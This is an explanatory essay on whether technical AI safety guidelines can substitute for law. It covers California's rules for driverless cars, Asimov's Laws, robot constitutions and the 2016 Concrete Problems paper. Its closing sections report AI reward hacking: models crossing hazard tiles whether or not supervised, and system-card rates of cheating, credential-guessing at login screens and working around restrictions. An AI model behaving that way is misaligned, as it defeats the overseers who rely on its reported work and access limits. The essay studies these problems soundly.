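# Whether technical AI safety guidelines can substitute for binding legal rules for autonomous systems

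## What guidelines, technical standards and laws each do

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots, and AI agents that write and run software. These systems sometimes cause accidents, meaning harm that their designers did not intend and that results from a system's design, training or use. For example, a driverless car might misread a line of traffic cones and drive in among road workers.

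Engineers, companies, standards bodies and governments have published a great deal of advice on preventing such accidents, most of it without legal force. Gornet (2025) analysed 436 charters on AI ethics alone in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis on European regulation. Whether advice can replace law, or needs legal force before firms change what they do, depends partly on what guidelines, technical standards and laws are each for. The example of a driverless taxi shows the differences.

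### The texts that apply to a driverless taxi

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. When one of its cars drives through San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat, an automated driving system steers, brakes and watches the road. Such a system consists of the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions.

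A guideline is published advice on safe design that nobody is legally obliged to follow. The guideline for the taxi comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. For nearly a decade, the agency has encouraged, but not required, manufacturers to submit a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment describing their approach to safety. Lawyers at the firm Covington note on its blog, Inside Global Tech, that NHTSA neither approves nor comments on these documents, and that manufacturers have tended to send high-level narratives.

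Technical standards are more exact than guidelines. Each is a numbered document from a standards body that sets requirements or methods, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. SAE J3016, from the engineering society SAE International, sorts driving automation into levels. A taxi that drives itself within a set area and never needs a passenger to take over is Level 4. UL 4600 covers the safety case for an autonomous product. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

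A binding rule is one in statute, regulation or case law whose breach has legal consequences, and the taxi is subject to the rules of two governments. Under federal law, nobody may sell a motor vehicle for public roads unless its manufacturer certifies that it meets federal safety standards or holds an exemption, according to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. Those standards have contained little about how a computer drives. In July 2026 the federal government was still working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

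California goes further, requiring a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before a driverless car can carry the public. In April 2026, the DMV tightened the permit requirements. A manufacturer must now test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one, and must prepare a safety case (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The state's Public Utilities Commission sets further requirements for taxi services.

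The safety case appears in both a voluntary standard and a regulation, but the two versions differ in content as well as legal force. Commenters on the draft rules complained that the DMV was asking for more than industry definitions such as the one in UL 4600, and the DMV rejected the complaint.

### Three jobs of a safety rule

To prevent accidents, a safety rule has to describe safe conduct, provide a way to check compliance, and set consequences for violations. A document can do one of these well without doing the others at all.

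Safe conduct is hard to describe. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, found no single concise definition of safety in use. Participants' definitions ranged from a car never exceeding the speed limit to the hope that bad things do not happen. They agreed that what counts as safe depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs care, and one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of vehicles that all have the same decision-making fault.

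Legislators and regulators are badly placed to settle such matters alone, and California's binding rule for autonomous vehicles takes much of its content from voluntary texts. The state's test for a permit is whether the driving system poses an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury", but the regulations don't define "unreasonable risk". California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* instead requires the applicant to describe evidence on five subjects: functional safety (what happens when a part fails), safety of the intended function (whether the car can act dangerously with nothing broken), artificial intelligence safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. The applicant must address each "in accordance with relevant standards and best practices".

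Voluntary guidelines and standards tend to provide few ways to check compliance. At the AI Standards Hub Global Summit in 2026, the OECD economist Luis Aranda said that standards "tell you what good looks like" without telling anyone how to measure it (White, *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*). California's rules for driverless cars provide some of the missing checks. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review a safety case. Manufacturers must report collisions, hard braking, immobilised cars and system failures. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car commit an apparent traffic violation has been able to send its manufacturer a notice, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. These rules give people outside the company evidence to examine, though they don't guarantee that officials will find a fault before it shows up on the road.

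Waymo faced the consequences of breaking the rules on November 11, 2026, when the California DMV barred its driverless cars from every freeway in the state, as KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reported. In May, its cars had driven into active construction zones on freeways. The company halted freeway rides, filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incursions, and returned to freeways in late July with updated software. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed section of U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic in San Francisco.

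The DMV based the order on an "imminent hazard", which California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines, roughly, as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep running while officials investigate. A company can demand a hearing, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To resume freeway driving, Waymo must produce evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles within their operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system was built for. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. That is a fair point about the incident's severity, but it also shows that a regulator can use a permit to act before anyone is harmed, which a claim for damages cannot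 do.

However, legal restrictions did not solve the problem in this case. The DMV imposed them after the May incursions, and the cars did it again.

### When a guideline substitutes for law

A guideline substitutes for law if it leads a firm to act the same way even when compliance requires extra money or time. This condition matters because firms have their own reasons to avoid crashes. Riders stop using dangerous taxis, and injured people sue. When the safe choice is also the cheap one, a company with a guideline and a company under a statute will behave alike, and nobody can tell from their behavior what effect either text had.

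A guideline is harder to substitute for a law when compliance is expensive, as it is under California's permit rules. A company with permission to drive on city streets that wants to add freeways must run at least 25,000 more test miles, update its safety case, apply to the DMV, and keep its cars off the new roads until the DMV approves. The application fee is only $3,275, but the miles and the waiting are expensive, particularly if a rival is about to open the same route. A guideline could recommend the same steps, but it would substitute for the rule only if companies took them without being required to. Alur and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they would, arguing that the AI industry treats safety as less of a priority because it is hard to turn into revenue. They are academic researchers making a case for public funding, and their claim is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

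Waymo's voluntary restraint may be sincere, but it cannot show what the company would have done without a regulator watching. Citing its "safety-first principles", Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order does not apply. It gave up paid rides that no regulator had forbidden. But the California order was already in force, and Waymo needed to persuade the DMV that it took the problem seriously. The pause in May has the same limitation as evidence, because the DMV was imposing restrictions in that period too.

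Guidelines also have to be compared with law as officials actually enforce it, which can be weak or short-lived. A guideline that most firms follow could well achieve more than a statute that nobody enforces. California's Teamsters union has already promised to sue over the state's April rules, and leading state and federal politicians have promised to undo them.

A guideline that fails the test can still be useful, because the test concerns only whether a country with good guidelines can do without the law. According to White, Florian Ostmann of the London School of Economics argued at the same 2026 summit that standards complement regulation and do some things that regulation cannot. The contents of California's safety case support this.

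### How a voluntary text gains legal force

A text that starts as advice need not remain advice. There are five main routes by which it can acquire legal force:

- A regulator can copy the text, or part of it, into a regulation, as California did when it defined an autonomous vehicle by the levels in SAE J3016.
- An authority can cite the text officially, as the European Commission does with certain standards that it has requested, so that a product which meets the standard enjoys a presumption of conformity with the law.
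- A statute can place officials or firms under a duty to have regard to the text, which means that they must weigh it when they decide but need not obey it.
- A statute can require a firm to publish a safety policy of its own and then to follow it.
- A court can treat the text as evidence of reasonable care when an injured person sues for negligence, that is, for harm caused by carelessness.

The routes differ in how tightly they bind. Copying a standard into a regulation binds tightly but is also rigid. California's definition names the April 2021 edition of SAE's J3016, so a later edition does not change California law until the DMV amends its regulation. Companies sometimes want this kind of borrowing. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the agency rewrote its draft definitions of a remote driver and a remote assistant to follow J3016 after companies objected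 that they did not match the industry's.

A standard cited in a law remains formally voluntary, but in practice citing it can be almost as binding as copying it into the law. Gornet finds that European standards with this status are often effectively mandatory, because manufacturers have no comparably easy way to show that they comply.

California's safety case requirement is looser than either. It refers to "relevant standards and best practices" without naming any document. The DMV also struck the words "compliance with" from the draft, and wants each manufacturer to explain which standards and methods it used. A company can then adopt better methods as engineers develop them, without waiting for an amendment. The drawback is that the company decides which standards and methods to use.

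### Four questions to ask of any text

The same four questions apply to a novelist's laws for robots, a United Nations driving regulation and an AI developer's safety policy. Three of the questions follow from the three functions of a safety rule, and the fourth, about consistency, concerns how to choose among competing texts.

Some requirements describe an act that an outsider could observe. California, for example, requires a manufacturer to direct its fleet out of an emergency zone within two minutes of receiving an official message. Other requirements set a goal, such as the absence of unreasonable risk, and people can disagree about whether a firm has met it.

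The California DMV concedes that "no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving systems" and that engineers recognise several approaches. This variety may be healthy while the field is young, but it also means that two companies can both follow good practice and do different things, and that a company in a hurry can look for the least demanding standard.

The party that verifies compliance might be the developer itself, an auditor that it pays, a regulator or, after an accident, a court. That party's access to evidence matters as much as its independence. The DMV asks manufacturers to describe how their evidence supports their safety case, but does not demand all the evidence, which it expects to be highly technical and voluminous. This is sensible for an agency with limited staff, but the reviewer depends on the company's account unless officials ask for more.

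The **consequence** of a breach can be a fine, a recall, a lost permit, damages, embarrassment or nothing. It also matters which failure triggers the penalty, because dangerous conduct and a false statement about safety are separate breaches. California can act on both. An applicant signs its plans and reports under penalty of perjury, and the DMV may immediately suspend the permit of a manufacturer that has misrepresented the safety of its driving system, even if none of its cars has crashed.

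## Asimov's Three Laws and written rules for robots

The best-known safety rules for autonomous machines come from a science fiction story. The American writer Isaac Asimov set them out in "Runaround", which the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed in March 1942. In substance, his Three Laws of Robotics are:

- **First Law:** A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
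- **Second Law:** A robot must obey human orders, unless obedience would break the First Law.
- **Third Law:** A robot must protect itself, unless that would break either of the other two.

Asimov worked out the Laws in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell. He had tired of plots in which robots destroy their makers, and wanted to write about machines that engineers had designed sensibly. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, traced his fascination with robots to reading Asimov as a teenager, according to Roger Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993). When Google published a research paper on AI accidents in 2016, the press compared it to the Laws.

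### How the Laws fail in Asimov's stories

In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury are running out of selenium, which their life support needs. They send a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool. Something near the pool is dangerous to robots, and Speedy circles the pool instead of reaching it.

The Second Law outranks the Third, so under the written rules Speedy should have fetched the selenium. But inside the robot, the Laws worked as forces of varying strength. The engineers gave the order casually, which weakened the Second Law, and because Speedy was expensive, his makers had strengthened the Third. At a certain distance from the pool the two forces balanced, and he could neither go forward nor come back. One of the engineers finally walked out into the lethal heat, and the First Law, which overrides the others, brought Speedy to the rescue. Two people nearly died because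 the makers had adjusted a safety rule to protect their investment, a change nobody could have learned of by reading the Laws.

The plot of "Liar!" (1941) depends on the word "harm", which the Laws leave undefined. A mind-reading robot concludes that disappointment hurts people, so it tells them what they want to hear instead of the truth, which fully complies with the First Law as the robot interprets it. AI researchers now call the same fault in chatbots sycophancy.

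The duty to prevent harm also causes trouble in "Little Lost Robot" (1947). People at a research station have to work for short periods in gamma radiation too weak to hurt them, and the robots keep rushing in to rescue them. Officials obtain some robots without the inaction clause. These robots may not injure anyone but need not save anyone. This creates a worse gap, because such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then let it fall.

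Asimov later added the Zeroth Law, which ranks above the other three. Two robots arrive at it in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). It forbids a robot to harm humanity, or to let humanity come to harm by doing nothing. This corrects a defect in the First Law, which would require a robot to protect one person even if everyone else died as a result. But a human character in the novel immediately objects that humanity is an abstraction that nobody can point to or see injured. Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) describes the new law as a doomsday clause, because it lets robots justify local atrocities by the greater good.

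Asimov's stories are weaker evidence about written rules than they look. He needed plots, and he was pleased to find "just enough ambiguity in the Three Laws" to supply them. A robot that obeys the Laws without incident makes a dull story, so the collection is a sample of failures. An ordinary taxi ride is a better test than the stories, which show how particular wording can go wrong but not how often it would.

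### A taxi ride under the First Law

Suppose a trip in a driverless taxi has a one-in-20-million chance of killing somebody. The figure is invented, but every vehicle carries some risk. If the First Law is absolute, it forbids the taxi from moving.

Now a passenger gets in with chest pains, and she has a one-in-100 chance of dying unless she reaches a hospital soon. If the taxi refuses to go, its inaction allows her to come to harm, so the First Law forbids both making the trip and refusing it.

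The obvious fix is to have the taxi compare the two risks and choose the smaller. Staying put is 200,000 times more dangerous than driving, so the taxi drives. Asimov's later robots reason roughly this way, accepting a small harm to prevent a larger one.

A rule that tells a self-driving taxi to choose the smaller harm still fails when a passenger wants to go to a restaurant. Any risk from driving, however small, is greater than the risk from not driving, so the taxi would always refuse the trip. To be useful, it needs a level of risk below which it may drive even when the trip won't save a life. Clarke noticed the same need in Asimov's stories, where a robot can hardly act without some danger to a person and has to keep that danger to a "tolerable level of risk".

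The taxi in this example may carry passengers if the limit is one death in 10 million trips, but not if it is one in 50 million. For a company that runs 20 million trips a year, the first limit allows an average of two deaths a year and the second allows 0.4.

Engineers can estimate how dangerous a trip is, but they cannot determine by measurement how many deaths a city should accept in exchange for taxis. A passenger can accept a risk for herself, but not for the cyclist in the next lane. The manufacturer has money at stake, as Speedy's makers did. The decision therefore falls to a legislature, a regulator acting on its behalf, or a court after somebody has been hurt. California's test of "unreasonable risk" sets a limit on acceptable danger, and the DMV has the authority to decide when a car exceeds it.

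A guideline can recommend a risk threshold, and a careful company may adopt it, but a cyclist exposed to that risk still has no reason to regard the matter as settled. Even a perfectly conscientious manufacturer lacks the standing to decide how much danger other people must put up with, so this argument for law doesn't depend on companies being careless or greedy.

Attempts to revive the Laws for today's AI tend to run into this problem. Open Forum's *Could Asimov's laws avoid an AI Chernobyl?* (2026) treats the Laws as perhaps one of the most interesting attempts so far to regulate AI. *Vindicating the Three Laws of Robotics* (2025) goes further and argues that the principles are sound and only the wording is bad. It rewrites them with explicit definitions, measurable parameters and formal logic, and adds consent.

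Better definitions would help with a case like "Liar!", but Nautilus points out that there is no universal definition of harm, so whoever writes one has to choose among competing views. Making a threshold in a research paper more precise also doesn't give it more authority over the cyclist.

### From laws for robots to duties for people

Clarke treated Asimov's fiction as a long thought experiment and asked whether it vindicates the Laws. He found that the robots' behaviour makes sense only if they follow several more laws that Asimov never wrote down. One forbids a robot to act unless the Laws govern its actions. Another forbids it to help build a robot that lacks them, and a third requires it to do the job its makers programmed it for. Teams of robots would need further laws about which robot gives orders to which. Each addition makes the set harder to apply, and the set soon loses the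 simplicity that made the original three attractive.

He concluded that nobody can reliably constrain robots by devising and applying a set of rules. Short stories are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, for the reason given above. It also depends heavily on the word "reliably", since a rule that fails now and then can still prevent most accidents. His practical advice is more convincing. He suggested that the substance of the Laws could guide the people who design, test and maintain robots. He also wanted each country to settle in advance who is legally responsible when a robot does harm, so that everyone involved would take care. He expected that once professional standards had matured, legislatures would have to devise ways of enforcing them.

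Brookings' *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* observes that military buyers want robots that can kill, refuse orders from most people and do not protect themselves, which is nearly the reverse of all three Laws. The article calls instead for a code of ethics covering what roboticists build and who may use it.

Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and David Woods of Ohio State University worked this idea into three replacement laws in 2009. Nautilus cites their paper for the view that responsibility should rest with the humans who design and deploy the machines. The two researchers noted that a robot is legally a product. When one hurts somebody, people look for whoever built it badly, set it up wrongly or failed to stop it. Their replacements are, in substance:

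- People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and its operators together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
- A robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles, so it might obey a supervisor and ignore a hacker.
- A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly to a person or another machine.

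Only the first of these three rules explicitly addresses people, but designers would have to carry out all three. To find out what the first rule means by the "highest legal standards", a robot builder has to look in the law. Where the law sets no standard, the rule depends on whatever the profession expects.

Murphy and Woods had doubts about those expectations. They wrote that some research groups had come to prefer asking forgiveness to asking permission. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to cross the United States in a self-driving car without all the necessary permissions, and was stopped in Kansas.

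Murphy and Woods also gave an example of a known precaution that manufacturers had not widely adopted. Since the 1960s, engineers had known how to make a robot refuse dangerous moves, such as driving into an obstacle, even when a person was steering. They thought the most likely reason was the cost of the extra sensors, which customers saw no need to pay for. If they were right, advice alone had failed where it was needed, in getting manufacturers to adopt a precaution that cost extra.

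In Britain, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds research, brought together a group of experts in 2010 who drew up five Principles of Robotics. The principles treat robots as tools and products, and people as the responsible agents. Designers should:

- not build robots solely or mainly to kill or injure people, except for national security
- make robots comply with existing law, including privacy law, as far as practicable
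- use processes that assure safety and security
- not use a robot's appearance of feeling to exploit vulnerable users
- make it possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

These duties are sensible, and a lawyer could work with them more easily than with Asimov's laws. But they have no legal force of their own, and two of the five depend on existing law, so they were plainly not meant to replace it.

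The European Parliament also took the Three Laws to be directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots, reasoning that nobody can convert the Laws into machine code. It did so in a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, which asked the European Commission to propose legislation but did not itself impose any duties.

### Constitutions for robots

The Parliament's conclusion has held up better than its reason. In 2009 roboticists could still dismiss Asimov's Laws because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have removed that obstacle, since developers can now write rules in plain English and give them to the model that controls a robot. According to Nautilus, some chatbots similarly learn from a loose list of principles, with a few hard rules for the most dangerous subjects.

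Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, developed this approach for robots at Google DeepMind. They focused on common-sense safety. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy or point a knife at a person. There are too many such cases to list, and an earlier robot constitution that researchers wrote by hand had trouble with the rare ones. The team therefore used AI models to generate both the rules and the test questions.

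The process starts with an ordinary photograph of a home or office, taken by a robot or by a person wearing a camera. A model that handles both images and text proposes a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator adds it to the photograph. The first model then generates situations for the new picture, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each. It also writes rules that would forbid the bad instructions.

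The same act can be right in one situation and wrong in another. Picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg may be fine for a robot demolishing furniture, but not for a butler clearing the dinner table. Because the model evaluates each instruction in its setting, it doesn't need one definition of "harm" for every case, which addresses part of the problem Asimov exploited.

A constitution is a collection of these rules, which the developer places at the start of the model's instructions. Before acting, the model checks whether a proposed action would break any of them. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model answers that this would violate the constitution's rule about fire hazards and suggests turning off the stove first. An outsider can read that answer and dispute it, which nobody could do with the forces inside Speedy's brain.

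Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark to measure how well constitutions work. Besides the altered photographs, it includes questions based on hospital injury reports, such as whether to use a vegetable slicer without its guard, and ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction. It contains about 2.9 million actions and instructions, nearly all for training, with 2,273 for testing. People voted on what the robot should do in some of the test cases, providing 1,140 labels.

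The best result, 84.3% agreement with the human judgments, came from a machine-written constitution, which beat both human-written constitutions and no constitution. The team had a model amend the rules to make them more general, which raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

Even at the top score, the model disagreed with people on roughly one question in six. Only some of those disagreements could lead to injury, because a robot loses a point for refusing a harmless request just as it does for carrying out a dangerous one. The score also dates from March 2025, and models have improved so much since then that a current one would very likely do better. A more serious limitation is that the benchmark measures agreement with the people who voted. Those voters in effect set the test's threshold of acceptable risk, although no public body had asked them to.

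Asimov did not foresee the problem of how long a robot's constitution should be. A short, general rule such as "do what's best for humanity" leaves nearly everything to the underlying model's judgment, which can work if the model is well aligned. Sermanet and colleagues found that a long, highly prescriptive constitution held up better when the model was hostile or compromised. This matters in practice because attackers have already used cleverly worded prompts to make commercial robots behave unsafely.

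A robot constitution has strong safety content and is easy to inspect, but its developer can write, amend or delete it without asking anyone. The DeepMind team did not propose one constitution for all robots, because rules have to suit different laws, cultures and workplaces. Two robots on the same street could therefore follow different constitutions. A robot's model may catch a violation and refuse to act, but if it doesn't, any penalty for the company has to come from the law or a contract.

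### What would enforce the Laws outside fiction

Asimov's robots obey the Three Laws because the manufacturer builds the Laws into each robot's "positronic" brain. Any fault serious enough to weaken the First Law would disable the robot long before it could hurt someone, so no inspector or court has to enforce the Laws. Real robots have no such brain, and without it the Laws do poorly on the four questions that apply to any safety text.

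Asimov's Three Laws require an outcome, the absence of harm, without specifying what a robot must do to achieve it. Manufacturers in the stories alter the laws to suit themselves, so the laws are not the single standard they appear to be. In the later novels, robots on the planet Solaria are taught that only people with a Solarian accent are human, so they can attack anyone else without breaking the First Law.

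Checking compliance is hard even in the stories. In "Little Lost Robot", an altered robot hides among dozens of identical-looking ones, and a specialist has to invent tests to find it. Clarke concluded that a real scheme would need audits and further controls to check those audits.

He noticed that Asimov's world depends on ordinary law for the consequences of a breach. If every robot must obey the Laws, it has to be illegal for a manufacturer to build one that doesn't. The manufacturer in the stories only leases its robots, so it remains their owner. This makes it fairly easy to decide who is liable when a robot injures someone, and it lets the manufacturer withdraw old models after 25 years at most. Those arrangements would work just as well for a robot without the Three Laws.

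## The 2016 paper Concrete Problems in AI Safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described five problems that can lead machine learning systems to cause accidents, and suggested experiments that might produce remedies. Amodei, Olah and four colleagues wrote the paper. Three of the six worked at Google and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The press compared the paper to Asimov's Laws.

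"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind for a system, but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. The paper treats hacking, deliberate misuse, privacy and fairness as separate topics. This definition suits engineers, who want to know where a design went wrong, but a regulator would find it awkward. If a company sells cleaning robots knowing that they break a vase a week, the damage is expected and so might not count as an accident, though the vase's owner has lost just as much.

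### How five questions became "five rules"

Google announced the paper on June 22, 2016, in the blog post *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. Olah (2016), who co-wrote the paper, called the five problems long-term research questions and "minor issues today". He phrased each one as a question, such as how to ensure that a robot doesn't knock over a vase to clean faster.

Press coverage presented the paper's research problems as rules. In *Read Google's five rules for human-friendly AI*, ITPro wrote that the five rules superseded Asimov's three. It dropped the words "how can we" from the questions, so the problem of how a robot can learn without dangerous experiments became a requirement that AI avoid damaging objects. ITPro also wrote that the rules were meant to prevent robots from ruling over humankind, although the researchers had written that accidents can be discussed productively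 without such extreme scenarios. Gizmodo used the word "rules" in its headline, *Google’s AI Safety Rules Are Way More Boring Than Asimov’s*, but "problems" in the text.

The change matters because a rule against knocking over vases works only if engineers know how to build a robot that obeys it. In 2016 they could do this for a vase they had thought of in advance, but not for everything else in the office. A reader of the ITPro article could easily have concluded that Google had adopted a safety code.

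### Side effects and the penalty on change

Most of the paper concerns reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to do whatever raises it. Suppose an office robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. An engineer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but she can't list everything else the robot might damage.

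One proposed remedy is an impact regularizer, which is a penalty on changing the environment in general. Say the route through the vase earns 10 points and the slower route round it earns 9. With the penalty, the robot's score becomes:

score = reward − (penalty weight × change caused)

If the broken vase counts as one unit of change, then with a weight of 0.5 the direct route scores 9.5 and the detour 9, so the robot breaks the vase. With a weight of 2, the direct route scores 8 and the robot takes the detour. Its choice changes at a weight of 1, where the two routes score the same.

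These figures are invented, and the paper gives none of its own. Amodei and colleagues specified neither the weight nor the measure of change, and they warned that the results could depend heavily on the measure. For example, a spinning fan could count as a constant part of the room under one measure and as constantly changing under another. If a manufacturer's measure counts the broken vase as only 0.1 units, a robot with a weight of 2 scores 9.8 on the direct route and smashes the vase. Two manufacturers could therefore both truthfully report that they penalise side effects with a weight of 2, even if one's robot avoids the vase and the other's breaks it.

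The penalty also applies to changes people want. Suppose the robot is crossing the room to mop up a spill, and mopping counts as four units of change. The robot would score zero by staying where it is.

| Penalty weight | Direct route, vase broken | Detour, vase intact | Stay put | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 | 9 − 0.5 × 4 = 7 | 0 | Breaks the vase and mops |
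| 2 | 10 − 2 × 5 = 0 | 9 − 2 × 4 = 1 | 0 | Goes round and mops |
| 3 | 10 − 3 × 5 = −5 | 9 − 3 × 4 = −3 | 0 | Leaves the spill on the floor |

Any weight between 1 and 2.25 gives the right behaviour for this spill, but no weight works for a bigger spill that counts as ten units. The weight must be above 1 to save the vase, but at any weight above 0.9 the detour scores less than doing nothing. The engineer can exempt the spill from the measure because she knows about it in advance. But cleaning also moves chairs, empties bins and wets floors, so she soon has to make lists again, this time of permitted changes.

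A designer who penalizes a robot for changing a room has to decide what to compare the room with. If she compares it with the room as the robot found it, the robot has a reason to stop anyone else from changing anything. It is fairer to compare it with how the room would have been if the robot had stood still, but standing still isn't always harmless, for instance when the robot is holding a heavy box.

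"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggests penalising a robot's power to cause changes, using a measure called empowerment, but describes two problems with this. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the robot can either press it or not. The penalty could also lead a robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

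### The other four problems

**Reward hacking** means earning the reward without doing what the designer wanted. If a cleaning robot's reward depends on how few messes it sees, it can close its eyes. If the reward depends on how much bleach it uses, it can pour bleach down the drain. The proposed remedies include combining several rewards, so that one trick is less likely to satisfy them all, and training a second system to look for cases where the reward is wrong. Engineers could also set trip wires by deliberately leaving loopholes open and monitoring them. Amodei and colleagues added that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while still doing less obvious harm.

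**Scalable oversight** concerns tasks whose results take a lot of time or effort to judge. The robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but keep a stray phone. The best judge would be someone who inspects the office for hours, but nobody can do that after every training run. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests giving the true evaluation on a small share of attempts, such as 10%, and having the system learn which easily measured signals, like visible dirt, predict it.

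**Safe exploration** is the problem of learning by trial and error without making a disastrous error. A robot may try different ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. When the dangers are few and known, engineers can program a robot to avoid them, for example by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. For other cases, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests practising in simulation and limiting experiments to situations from which the robot can recover.

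**Distributional shift** occurs when a system is used in conditions that differ from its training. A robot that learned to clean factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pet with soap. The aim is a system that often performs well in the new setting and detects when it doesn't, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Training in many different settings may help. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes most machine learning systems as having an implicit contract under which they have to work only if conditions match the training exactly, which is hard to check and rare in practice.

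### What an inspector could check

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sets no threshold for acceptable side effects and gives no procedure for testing them. An official inspecting a robot manufacturer could use the paper to ask whether the engineers had thought about side effects, but not to decide how many vases a robot may break. The experiments it proposes, such as a toy room with a block to move and vases to avoid, were meant to test whether a method works at all, not whether a product is fit for sale.

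She would also struggle to establish whose job it is. The "we" in "how can we ensure" means the research community. The robot's manufacturer, its software supplier and the firm that put it in the office could each say the job belongs to the others, and the paper imposes no penalty if they all do nothing.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes its ideas on side effects and reward hacking as preliminary, and states that a good method for limiting side effects would not replace extensive testing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the 2016 paper's five definitions with real cases and identifies parts of the risk that such frameworks do not adequately address.

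It would be unfair to fault the paper for this, because it was a research agenda. A legislature can't require robots to pass a side-effects test that nobody has invented. Before officials can reject a system for failing, someone has to define the problem, build a trial version of it, and find out whether any system can pass.

This defence is sound, but it covers only tests, and a legal duty can come before a test exists. California forbids driverless cars that pose an unreasonable risk and requires the manufacturer to argue that its cars do not. Because the rule sets no numerical threshold for that risk, the state did not have to wait for engineers to agree on a measure of change.

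### From toy rooms to language models

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), one of the first trial versions of these problems, is a set of small games on a grid. In each game about a badly specified goal, the agent sees a reward, while the researchers also keep a hidden performance score that includes a safety objective missing from the reward.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports the scores for the side-effects game, in which a box stands in the agent's way. Pushing the box straight down, which the designers count as damage, earns a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of only 35. Taking a detour to push it sideways earns 43 on both. A safe agent gives up two visible points to avoid a hidden ten-point penalty. An inspector could use a test like this because it has a fixed set-up and a known right answer. But the answer is known only because the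 designers decided in advance what counts as damage and how many points to deduct for it.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the nine games to text and tested four language models on them, none among today's strongest. In one game, a shortcut crosses a hazardous tile, and the visible reward includes the penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. All four models tended to take the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score.

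The instructions did not mention the goal or the danger, so some of this may be ignorance rather than hacking. Çağatan and Zhao tested this in a different game, a boat race. Telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, still well short of the maximum of about 45. They also trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, and the gap between the visible and hidden scores grew.

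High scores can also mislead. One game tests whether an agent resists being switched off. A model from the Chinese Qwen family got a near-perfect score and would have passed an inspection based only on scores. But its reasoning showed that it had walked into the switch-off tile because it mistook the tile for an object to collect.

### Reward hacking in current models

Developers now measure reward hacking in the systems they sell. Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic screened training episodes, ran separate tests and monitored how its own staff used the model.

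| What Anthropic counted | Approximate rate |
|---|---|
| Coding episodes in training in which cheating earned a reward | 0.06% |
| Training episodes in which the model tried to cheat | 20% |
| New computer-use tasks with reward hacking | 15% |
| Computer-use tasks blocked by a login screen in which the model tried to guess or find credentials | 100% |
| Monitored responses in internal use in which the model worked around restrictions | under 0.01% |

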